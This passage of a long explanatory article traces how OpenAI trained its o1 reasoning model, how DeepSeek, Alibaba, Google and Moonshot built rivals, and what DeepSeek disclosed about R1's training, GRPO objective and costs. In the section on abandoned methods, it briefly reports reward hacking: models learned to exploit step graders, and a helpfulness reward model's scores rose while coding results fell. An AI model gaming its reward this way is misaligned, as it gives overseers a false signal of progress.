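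The traces are much weaker evidence about training. A developer could run a tree search during training, write out the search as one text, including its wrong turns, and train the model on the result. The model would then backtrack within one continuous text, as o1-preview did. Rush and Ritter describe published research of this kind. So the traces were strong evidence against search at answering time, but all four candidates remained possible explanations of how o1 had learned.

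Commenters on *o1 a technical primer* disagreed about how far to trust OpenAI's post. One warned against reading too much into single sentences of marketing, since "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" could be a generous description of almost any language model. Another replied that the traces suggested more than hype, even if OpenAI had picked the best ones.

o1's uneven improvement was a further clue to how OpenAI had trained it. o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with GPT-4o's 60.3%, but improved little or not at all on writing tasks. In the same discussion, a commenter inferred that OpenAI had rewarded the model largely through automatic checks on mathematics, code and test questions. The inference is sensible but uncertain, because o1 gained 33 percentage points in physics and only 8 in biology on GPQA Diamond, although a program can check both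 kinds of answer. Long reasoning may help more with calculation, however the model was rewarded.

Remarks by OpenAI's researchers narrowed the range of methods o1 might have used more than the charts did. One of them, quoted by Lambert and also by Rush and Ritter, said that a model that generated and refined its own reasoning traces through reinforcement learning could do better than one trained on traces written by people. Rivals could infer from this that they shouldn't spend heavily on hiring people to write out their reasoning.

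The interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* acknowledged that his guests could say only so much, but they did share some details. Brown contrasted o1's general way of thinking for longer with Monte Carlo tree search, which was used in AlphaGo but, he said, doesn't work in poker. Lightman recalled that a model trained "with this method" beat all of the team's specialised mathematics systems, and that its traces showed it stopping to identify its own mistakes. *o1 a technical primer* quotes Brown as saying that the team had been discussing how to produce such behaviour when the model developed it on its own. If so, "learning to correct" is unlikely to be how o1 was trained, because OpenAI would not have needed to build corrections into the training examples.

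Outside researchers still disagreed about how o1 worked at the end of the year. Lambert now favoured the explanation that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers, with some help from models that pointed out errors in failed attempts. According to *o1 a technical primer*, Rush considered process rewards the most likely explanation. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a December roadmap for reproducing o1, listed search as one of four main components.

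Four candidates is a short list for a well-funded lab, though, and it could start with the simplest. DeepSeek later got backtracking in R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and a set format, so the main objection to guess and check did not apply to a closely related method. This doesn't establish that OpenAI used the same method. The clues helped much less with the training settings. A rival still had to find out how to group attempts into batches, whether to train only on attempts by the latest version of the model, and how tightly to hold the model to its starting point. *o1 a technical primer* places the real difficulty in details like these. OpenAI had removed much of the doubt about whether the work would succeed, but rivals still had to do most of it. On launch day, Willison expected other labs to start replicating the results.

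### What OpenAI disclosed later

OpenAI's fullest account of the o-series in the following months was *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), a paper the company described as a "high-level overview". It says that OpenAI had trained o1 to write and run code while reasoning, which was not in the launch post. It also explains how o1-ioi, a special version of o1, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

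To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. For each part of a contest problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It generated 256 test inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the programs' test results, penalized groups it had already tried, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI tuned the weights in this ranking on earlier years' contests. o1-ioi scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for randomly chosen submissions.

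The paper then reports that o3, o1's successor, did better without this machinery. For each problem, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs from o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most thinking. These scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During reinforcement learning, o3 had also learned on its own to check its work by writing a slow but simple program that was sure to be right and comparing its outputs with those of the fast program it was going to submit.

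OpenAI had therefore explained in detail a procedure that its newer model no longer needed. The useful lesson for a rival was to invest in more reinforcement learning rather than hand-built selection. OpenAI said o3 used significantly more training compute than o1 but gave no amounts, and it again left out the algorithm, rewards, data and model size. By then a rival could find an algorithm in DeepSeek's R1 paper, which OpenAI's researchers cite.

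## How did other labs build reasoning models before the method was published?

OpenAI launched o1-preview 130 days before DeepSeek published its method for building R1. Until then, other labs that wanted to build a reasoning model had to rely on OpenAI's clues and older research. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI all succeeded. The table lists their releases in date order, with the 2024 AIME score each developer reported.

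| Date | Model | Days since o1-preview | AIME 2024 | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 0 | 44.6% (the unreleased o1: 74.4%) | Scores, two curves, sample traces |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | 52.5% | Scores, one curve, full traces; no method |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 76 | None in the model card | Weights, starting model, known faults, full traces; no method in the card |
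| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 98 | 73.3% for the update of 21 January | Traces; no method or model size |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 130 | 77.5% | Training techniques, data recipes and infrastructure |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 79.8% | Recipe, weights, full traces |

### How close the followers came

DeepSeek was first, with R1-Lite-Preview. The company claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and MATH, showed users the model's reasoning as it wrote, and promised to release open models later. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted that DeepSeek had not shared a model card or any training details. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on MATH by 91.6% to 85.5% and on AIME by about eight percentage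 points, which is roughly one more correct answer on a 15-question paper. It trailed o1-preview on GPQA Diamond and on tests of coding and logic puzzles.

DeepSeek also had its own version of OpenAI's thinking-time chart. R1-Lite-Preview's AIME accuracy rose from 21% when it reasoned for fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% when it reasoned for more than 100,000. Its base model was smaller than DeepSeek-V2.5, which had 236 billion parameters. The full R1 came 61 days later and used the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so some of the jump in AIME accuracy from 52.5% to 79.8% probably came from the new base model rather than better reinforcement learning.

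Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview a week after DeepSeek's preview. The model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, names the model it started from (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) and describes the architecture down to the number of attention heads, but its only description of training is "Pretraining & Post-training". The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* reported strong results on AIME and MATH, and that the model appeared to match OpenAI's latest models in some areas and sometimes beat them.

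The faults listed in Qwen's card are a better clue to how the team might have trained the model. QwQ could switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching a conclusion. DeepSeek later reported language mixing in R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning alone. This is weak evidence that Qwen had trained QwQ in a similar way, because a model can also pick up such habits from another model's reasoning traces.

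Google disclosed even less than Alibaba. In its documentation, Google described Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a model "trained to generate the 'thinking process'" it goes through. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, added that the company saw promising results when it increased the computation used at answering time (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Neither statement mentions reinforcement learning, so Google was vaguer about its method than OpenAI was about o1's. Willison (2024) reported in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"* that he could read the model's reasoning through the API on launch day, but according to a later version of Google's documentation, the API does not return it.

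The January update to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covered by Li (2025) in *Updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model now available*, scored 73.3% on AIME and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives o1 74.4% and 77.3% on the same tests. Google released the update one day after DeepSeek published its paper, too soon for the paper to have shaped the training. Google had therefore nearly matched o1's announced AIME score without a published method to follow.

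Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and described its training in some detail. The training used reinforcement learning without tree search, step-by-step reward models, or the second network that many such algorithms use to predict rewards. The model scored 96.2% on a 500-problem version of MATH and reached the 94th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site.

The developers reported these scores and chose the tests and comparisons. Most of the tests cover mathematics and code, where it is easiest to reward a model for correct answers. The scores are good evidence that the other labs had found a way to train models for such problems, but weaker evidence that their models were as useful as o1 for other tasks.

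### Methods that were public before o1

Other labs had plenty of published research to build on. Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models*, a history written shortly after R1's release, begins in January 2022, when Google researchers showed that a model solves more problems if the examples in its prompt include written-out reasoning. That May, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that just adding "let's think step by step" also helped. Another method from 2022 was to sample several lines of reasoning and combine their answers. OpenAI did much the same when it took the most common of o1's 64 answers. In May 2023, two groups, publishing two days apart, described methods for generating several possible next thoughts and keeping the most promising.

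All these techniques use more compute to answer a question without changing the model. Results showed that this could help, but not how to train a model to use the extra compute well.

One way to build a reasoning model was STaR, a method from 2022. A model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and its developers train it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. They can then repeat the process with the improved model. STaR is close to "guess and check", which Rush and Ritter later listed among the possible explanations of how o1 worked.

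Another approach was to use step-by-step reward models. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the outcome, because rewarding intermediate steps can backfire. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may chase pieces and lose the game. DeepMind researchers suggested in 2022 that written reasoning could be an exception, because an arithmetic error partway through a proof never helps to complete it. OpenAI's researchers developed this idea in "Let's Verify Step by Step", for which they trained a model to grade each step of a solution. These grades show where a solution went wrong, whereas an outcome reward shows only that it failed. Synthesis AI says that the technique improved results.

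DeepSeek had published the algorithm it would use for R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in its DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024. A training algorithm needs some baseline for judging whether an answer did better than expected. PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI had long favoured, usually gets one from a second network that predicts the reward. GRPO instead has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

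$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Dropping the second network saves a lot of memory, which matters when the model is large.

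AI2, Lambert's institute, also contributed in November 2024, after o1 but before R1, by releasing Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training chat models. It called the last stage of the recipe "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and the name came into common use.

So by late November anyone could read about verifiable rewards, an algorithm that used them efficiently, and evidence that long reasoning helps. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Lambert, whose team had built Tülu 3, explained how DeepSeek's work differed. AI2 normally trained its models for hundreds of reinforcement-learning steps, each one update of the weights, and its largest forthcoming models for only about 50. R1-Zero's charts show thousands of steps. Lambert regarded R1's first two training stages as scaled-up versions of ideas that people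 had already discussed extensively. He also stressed that the method needs a strong base model that can handle long texts, which most academic groups could not train themselves.

### The search and step-reward guesses

Many outside researchers expected something more complicated. Synthesis AI quotes one of them, Subbarao Kambhampati, who suggested imagining a "generalized AlphaGo" applied to a language model. The moves would be pieces of reasoning, the reward would come from known answers, and reinforcement learning would assign credit to the moves. When answering a question, the model could also play out possible continuations, as a Go program does.

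Kambhampati's guess was sensible, because AlphaGo was the best-known system that improved with more thinking time, and Hunter Lightman, the first author of OpenAI's step-reward paper, had gone on to work on o1. Judged against R1, Kambhampati was right about the known answers and the reinforcement learning, but R1 did not need the search.

The Generative AI Research Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University documented its attempt to replicate o1 in a series of papers called "O1 Replication Journey". The first came out in October 2024, after a month of work. It proposed "journey learning", which means training a model on full solution attempts, including mistakes and corrections, instead of only the clean solutions in ordinary training data. Early results were encouraging, and the researchers planned to add step-by-step reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. Less than two months later, they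 reported that training on o1's own outputs worked better and required none of these techniques.

Zhang and colleagues built o1-Coder for programming, combining step-by-step rewards with a tree search to improve the model's thinking as it answered. The December roadmap *Scaling of Search and Learning* covered many kinds of reward and search, for both training and answering. Synthesis AI calls it full of educated guesses but "still just a roadmap", because it came without a model to test its ideas.

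R1 and Kimi k1.5 reached o1's announced AIME score without tree search or step-by-step rewards. OpenAI may still have used one or both in training o1. But anyone who had put off trying the simple method because it seemed too crude to have produced o1 had made a serious mistake.

### What secrecy cost the followers

The strongest labs, at least, seem to have lost little time to these guesses. DeepSeek had a model at o1-preview's level in mathematics 69 days after o1's launch. If its failed experiments with search and step rewards took place in that period, they delayed it by ten weeks at most. They may have happened earlier, in which case o1's secrecy didn't cause them. The Shanghai group moved from a month-old plan built around search to a different approach in less than two months, and some of its work on backtracking was still useful.

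But followers did learn that the goal was reachable. An invented example shows how much that can be worth. Suppose there are four plausible methods, each costs $5 million to test, and a working reasoning model is worth $40 million. A lab that knows exactly one method works, but not which, will test 2.5 of them on average, spending $12.5 million and coming out $27.5 million ahead. If it knew the method, it would spend only $5 million, so the secrecy costs it $7.5 million.

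Now suppose nobody has built such a model, and the lab puts the chance that any of the four works at 20%. Its expected return is $8 million, but its expected cost is $18.5 million because it will probably test all four and find nothing. A sensible lab wouldn't start the project. In this example, the announcement matters far more than the recipe because it turns a project that loses money on average into one that makes money.

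Real labs' numbers are less simple, and some labs may have been confident before September 2024. The example also leaves out delay, which could hurt a lab with a product to sell more than the money spent on failed tests. Still, it fits the difference in scale that Lambert described. Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on a very large model are expensive to run on a hunch, and OpenAI's training chart gave other labs a reason to expect accuracy to keep rising.

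Lambert concluded from R1 that new technical recipes normally don't give lasting protection from competitors, because a proof of concept or a leak spreads the knowledge. The first 130 days support this for large companies, but less so for everyone else. In the same article he complained that reasoning research had until then lacked a clear founding paper and had relied on "potentially misleading blog posts". AI2 had the staff and had published the reward method, but had not produced a match for o1. Lambert expected much more progress, and more of it in the open, now that R1's recipe was available. Secrecy therefore probably hindered universities and non-profit institutes more than it hindered OpenAI's commercial rivals, though that was presumably not its purpose.

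OpenAI did benefit from keeping its method secret. Lambert thought it had been able to charge more for o1 partly because it was "the only model in town". OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1. But o1 was without a competitor for at most 130 days.

### Copying or parallel work?

A model released after o1 was not necessarily a response to it. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called Alibaba's model "clearly inspired by OpenAI's work". DeepSeek's November announcement compared its model with o1-preview and included a chart much like OpenAI's. But a lab would present its model this way even if it had started first, because customers wanted to know how a new model compared with the one they had heard of.

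Start dates would be better evidence, but release announcements rarely give them, and DeepSeek's does not. The DeepSeekMath paper shows that the company was using reinforcement learning on mathematics seven months before o1, so it already had the algorithm and people who understood it. The paper doesn't show that they were already training a model to reason at length.

In November 2024, two months before Kimi k1.5, Moonshot demonstrated k0-math, a model that broke problems into parts, found its own errors and tried again. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* reported, from Moonshot's own tests, that k0-math reached 83% of the AIME score of o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller, cheaper reasoning model. The demonstration came two months after o1's launch, which is quick for a project begun from nothing, though perhaps not for a team that already had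 the training software and a suitable base model.

Google has the clearest claim to earlier work of its own. When the January update came out, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said the company had been "pioneering these types of planning systems for over a decade", starting with AlphaGo. It had also built AlphaProof for mathematical proofs and AlphaGeometry for geometry problems. But Hassabis was promoting a product, and we can't tell from a decade of planning research when Google began to train Flash Thinking.

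The timing of the releases suggests that o1 influenced these labs. Four companies released comparable models in the four months after September 2024. If the labs had been working completely independently, one of them might well have done so earlier. But better base models could also explain the timing, if they had only recently become good enough for the method to work and several labs reached that point together. The two explanations are hard to separate because OpenAI would have been among the first to benefit from better base models.

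Some well-funded labs were slower. In December, Willison wondered whether Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or Amazon were developing a reasoning model. None of them had released one when R1 appeared, although they had seen the same charts and sample traces. Money and OpenAI's clues were evidently not enough to produce a competitor in 130 days. The labs that managed it probably already had relevant work under way, and o1 gave them a reason to put more people and chips on it.

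## What did DeepSeek publish about R1, and what did it keep back?

Until January 2025, the labs catching up with o1 had explained their methods no better than OpenAI had. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence and a preprint on how it had trained the model. The licence lets anyone run, change and sell R1 and, as Lambert pointed out in Interconnects, train other models on its outputs. DeepSeek disclosed much more on 17 September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement on data, settings and costs.

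### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek put each training problem into a short template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, had the model write several attempts, and scored each one.

The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint describes an accuracy reward for a verifiably correct final answer and a format reward for keeping the reasoning between a pair of markers. DeepSeek did not ask for double-checking or any other strategy in the prompt template, or specifically reward one, because it wanted to see what the model would develop unprompted.

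The preprint left out the size of the rewards, which the *Nature* version gives as 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts these rewards with subjective ones based on people's preferences about chatbot text.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had announced for o1. The model was much weaker than o1 at programming, with a Codeforces rating of 1,444 against 1,843.

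DeepSeek also counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" in the model's reasoning and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. A lab that stopped training after a few hundred steps, as AI2 normally did, might never have seen this increase.

R1-Zero's AIME score is 71.0% in the January preprint but 77.9% in the *Nature* supplement. Lambert had noticed in January that the training curve still seemed to be rising, so DeepSeek may have tested a later version of the model. But R1-Zero's scores on MATH and Codeforces did not change between the preprint and its later revision, which would be odd if the model had been trained further.

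### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with GRPO, which compares each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at it. The algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i|q)}\qquad D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i|q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i|q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}-1$$

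Here $q$ is a question and $o_i$ is one of the $G$ answers the model wrote before the update. The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely the updated model is to write the same answer. $A_i$ is the answer's advantage, as defined earlier. If two of eight answers are correct, the advantage is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

The clip function stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a correct answer 20% more likely raises its term from 1.73 to 2.08, and making it even more likely raises the term no further. For a wrong answer, the gain stops once the model is 20% less likely to write it. A later revision of the preprint credits one researcher, Zhibin Gou, with a "large PPO clipping strategy" that improved GRPO, which suggests that DeepSeek's $\varepsilon$ was unusually large.

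The last term, $D_i$, penalises drift away from a reference model, an earlier copy of the model being trained. If the updated model is twice as likely as the reference to write an answer, $D_i$ is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. In a smaller run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.0002, very small compared with an advantage of 1.73.

In the same run, each update used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The model wrote 8,192 attempts at a time, which DeepSeek split into 16 batches, one per update. By the last batch, the model was learning from attempts written by a version of itself from 15 updates earlier. DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 updates. After o1's launch, rivals had to find such settings for themselves.

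PPO needs a second network, called a value model, which predicts the reward from a half-written answer. It is usually about as large as the model it helps to train. For R1, that would have meant a second network of 671 billion parameters. Hugging Face needed sixteen H100 processors just to hold a network of that size. Training takes even more memory, because the software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. GRPO replaces the value model with a group average, which takes up almost no memory.

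DeepSeek gives two further reasons for avoiding PPO. Long reasoning makes it hard for a value model to judge a partial answer, because the model being trained may later contradict what it has written. PPO also usually penalises drift from the reference model at every token, which may discourage long answers.

GRPO was not essential, though. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its usual default but nearly caught up after careful tuning. A rival that didn't know about GRPO could probably have used PPO instead, at greater expense.

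### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

R1's training began with a "cold start", fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand long worked examples. According to the *Nature* supplement, R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

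DeepSeek calls the motive for this stage "primarily product-driven". Users liked reasoning in the first person, and R1 writes "I" much more often than R1-Zero, which mostly used "we" or no pronoun at all. DeepSeek adds that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence. People edited the examples R1 learned from, which matters when reading its traces for signs of what the model is like.

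DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for keeping to one language. It tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, which mixed languages more and more during training if the reward was left out. The reward kept the model's language consistent, and the model did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek accepted this loss to make the output readable.

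In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling, generating several responses to each problem with the second-stage model and keeping only the good ones. Where a fixed rule could not check the answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which DeepSeek added some 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. The exact total was 804,745, including 395,285 samples in mathematics and 211,129 in code. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set rather than continuing to train the second-stage model, which had served mainly to generate good examples.

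The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning on a mix of problems. Fixed checks scored the reasoning problems, and two reward models trained on ranked responses scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the model's scores after each training stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of another model.

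| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After the cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reasoning reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

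R1-Zero scored within two percentage points of R1 on AIME and higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond. The cold start lowered the model's AIME score by nearly 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples, and the score took two more stages to recover. R1's extra training stages mostly made the model more useful for conversation and programming. DeepSeek calls the last stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, which is an odd description given that the model's Codeforces rating rose 283 points.

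A rival that only wanted to match o1 in mathematics could have stopped at R1-Zero, which is also the simplest part of the training method to describe.

### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

Many outsiders had expected o1 to depend on step-by-step rewards or tree search. DeepSeek tried both and explained why it gave them up.

DeepSeek described three problems with reward models that grade each step of a model's reasoning. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a given step is right, because models grade unreliably and people are too slow to do it at scale. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the grader, so the developer has to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek found such graders good at picking the best of several finished answers, but not worth the extra computation during large-scale training.

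The tree search followed the loop that had worked for AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its reasoning into marked steps, searched over possible steps with the help of a value model, trained both models on the resulting answers, and repeated the process. A chess position offers a few dozen moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was a bigger problem because it guided every step of the search, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough for the loop to keep improving the model.

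Step rewards, tree search and PPO's value model all require judging unfinished reasoning, which is difficult. A Go position has a definite value if both sides play perfectly from there, but a wrong step in a long solution may do no harm if the model corrects it later. DeepSeek avoided the problem by waiting for the final answer before assigning rewards.

The *Nature* version adds two more failures. DeepSeek's early experiments used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A university that tried the same method on a 7-billion-parameter model might reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

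In the other failure, the helpfulness reward model's scores kept rising during training while the trained model's results on Codeforces fell. The preprint had warned of this kind of reward hacking, and the supplement includes a chart of it. DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps where it had no reliable reward.

One experiment in the same supplement doesn't fit the account of small models. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 steps, after which the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Perhaps a model specialised in mathematics needs fewer parameters.

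The date of this experiment also bears on whether DeepSeek was following OpenAI. DeepSeek writes that it "conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B (released August 2024) prior to the launch" of o1. If "prior" refers to the experiments, DeepSeek was already doing large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics before o1 appeared, and R1 was less influenced by OpenAI's announcement than the release dates suggest. But DeepSeek may mean only that Alibaba released the model before o1. Its stated purpose was to use a base model that had not been trained on a reasoning model's traces, which depends on when the base model was made, not when the experiments were run.

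### What the *Nature* version added

The preprint gave the order of the training stages but few details. In January, Lambert complained in Interconnects that DeepSeek said it summed its rewards but didn't give their scales. He also wanted to know about the training data, which he called "absolutely crucial", and the software that ran the reinforcement learning. In May, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, still listed the data and the settings for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as missing.

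| Item | Preprint, January 2025 | *Nature* version, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reasoning | Types, but no values | 1 or 0 for mathematics and multiple-choice science |
| Reinforcement-learning problems | Types only | Number, subject and source in outline |
| Fine-tuning data | About 800,000 samples | 804,745 samples, with counts and average lengths by subject |
| Training settings | Few | Learning rates, batch sizes, group size and others |
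| Training software | Not described | Design described |
| Failures | Step rewards and tree search | Also small base models and a hacked reward model |
| Cost | Not given | GPU-hours and dollars |

The supplement describes about 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. It also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing tasks taken from GitHub. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct. Another lab could manage to collect about 80,000 problems, so rivals learned from the supplement that they didn't need an enormous dataset.

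DeepSeek also explained how it used its GPUs efficiently during training. The training software divides the work into generating answers, running the reward and reference models, applying fixed checks, and updating the weights. It moves models out of GPU memory when they aren't needed and runs the slow checks while other work continues.

Peer review prompted at least some of these additions. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from *Nature*'s news pages, reports that in response to reviewers, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, and described the model in less human terms. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, called the review "a very welcome precedent". DeepSeek published the details 240 days after the preprint, too late to help anyone who had started rebuilding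 R1 in January.

### What the $294,000 covers

The figure in the *Nature* version that attracted the most attention was R1's training cost of $294,000. DeepSeek calculated it by assuming that an Nvidia H800 rents for $2 an hour. Readers can check most of the cost table using information in the text.

| Stage | Processors and hours | GPU-hours in DeepSeek's table | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
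| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 = 101,376 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | Not broken down | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 = 40,960 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek says that training R1 took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days is 96 hours. With 96 hours, the total cost would be about $310,000.

The two runs together lasted 278 hours, or less than twelve days. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours is about 17 GPU-years. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used roughly 74 GPU-years, but an H800 does far more in an hour than the GPUs Facebook used in 2018.

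The largest omission from the table is the cost of the base model. DeepSeek spent about $6 million on it, according to Scientific American, some 20 times the cost in the table. The article explains this in its text, but its subheading says that DeepSeek made R1 "for $300,000".

DeepSeek's table also leaves out the experiments that led to R1. The supplement mentions trial runs on A100 processors with a 30-billion-parameter model, which gave DeepSeek the confidence to scale up, but it doesn't give their cost. The table doesn't include the small models that failed to learn, the work on step rewards and tree search, or the pay of researchers and annotators.

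For a company that already has a strong base model and knows which method works, $294,000 is a fair guide to the computing cost. It is a very poor guide to the cost of discovering the method, which DeepSeek's publication spared everyone else.

### What stayed private

A section of the *Nature* supplement lists the open weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models distilled from R1, along with code for running the models and a sample of data. The list does not include the code that trained R1, the reinforcement-learning problems, the 804,745 fine-tuning samples or the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

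DeepSeek published some of the prompts it gave to other models, which partly make up for the missing data. They include prompts for judging answers, generating test cases for code, and turning rough reasoning into a clean solution. Another team could use them to build a similar dataset, though not the same one.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* that criticizes the opaque account of R1's training data and the difficulty of reproducing the results. The criticism is right about R1 itself, since nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the run that produced it. It applies less to the method, because other teams can try the same algorithm and training stages on their own problems.

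The missing training data also makes it harder for outsiders to trust R1's scores. The AIME took place in February 2024, but V3-Base was trained on text collected up to July 2024, which may have included the exam and its solutions. DeepSeek says that it removed texts sharing any run of ten words or word-pieces with test questions or solutions, including about six million in mathematics alone, and drew its later mathematical training problems from competitions before 2023. It acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. Outsiders can't search for these without the data, so they have to rely on DeepSeek's account or on R1's results in newer competitions.

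DeepSeek kept its training data private, which also makes it hard to settle OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers denied the allegation in their exchanges with the reviewers.

### Why DeepSeek says it publishes

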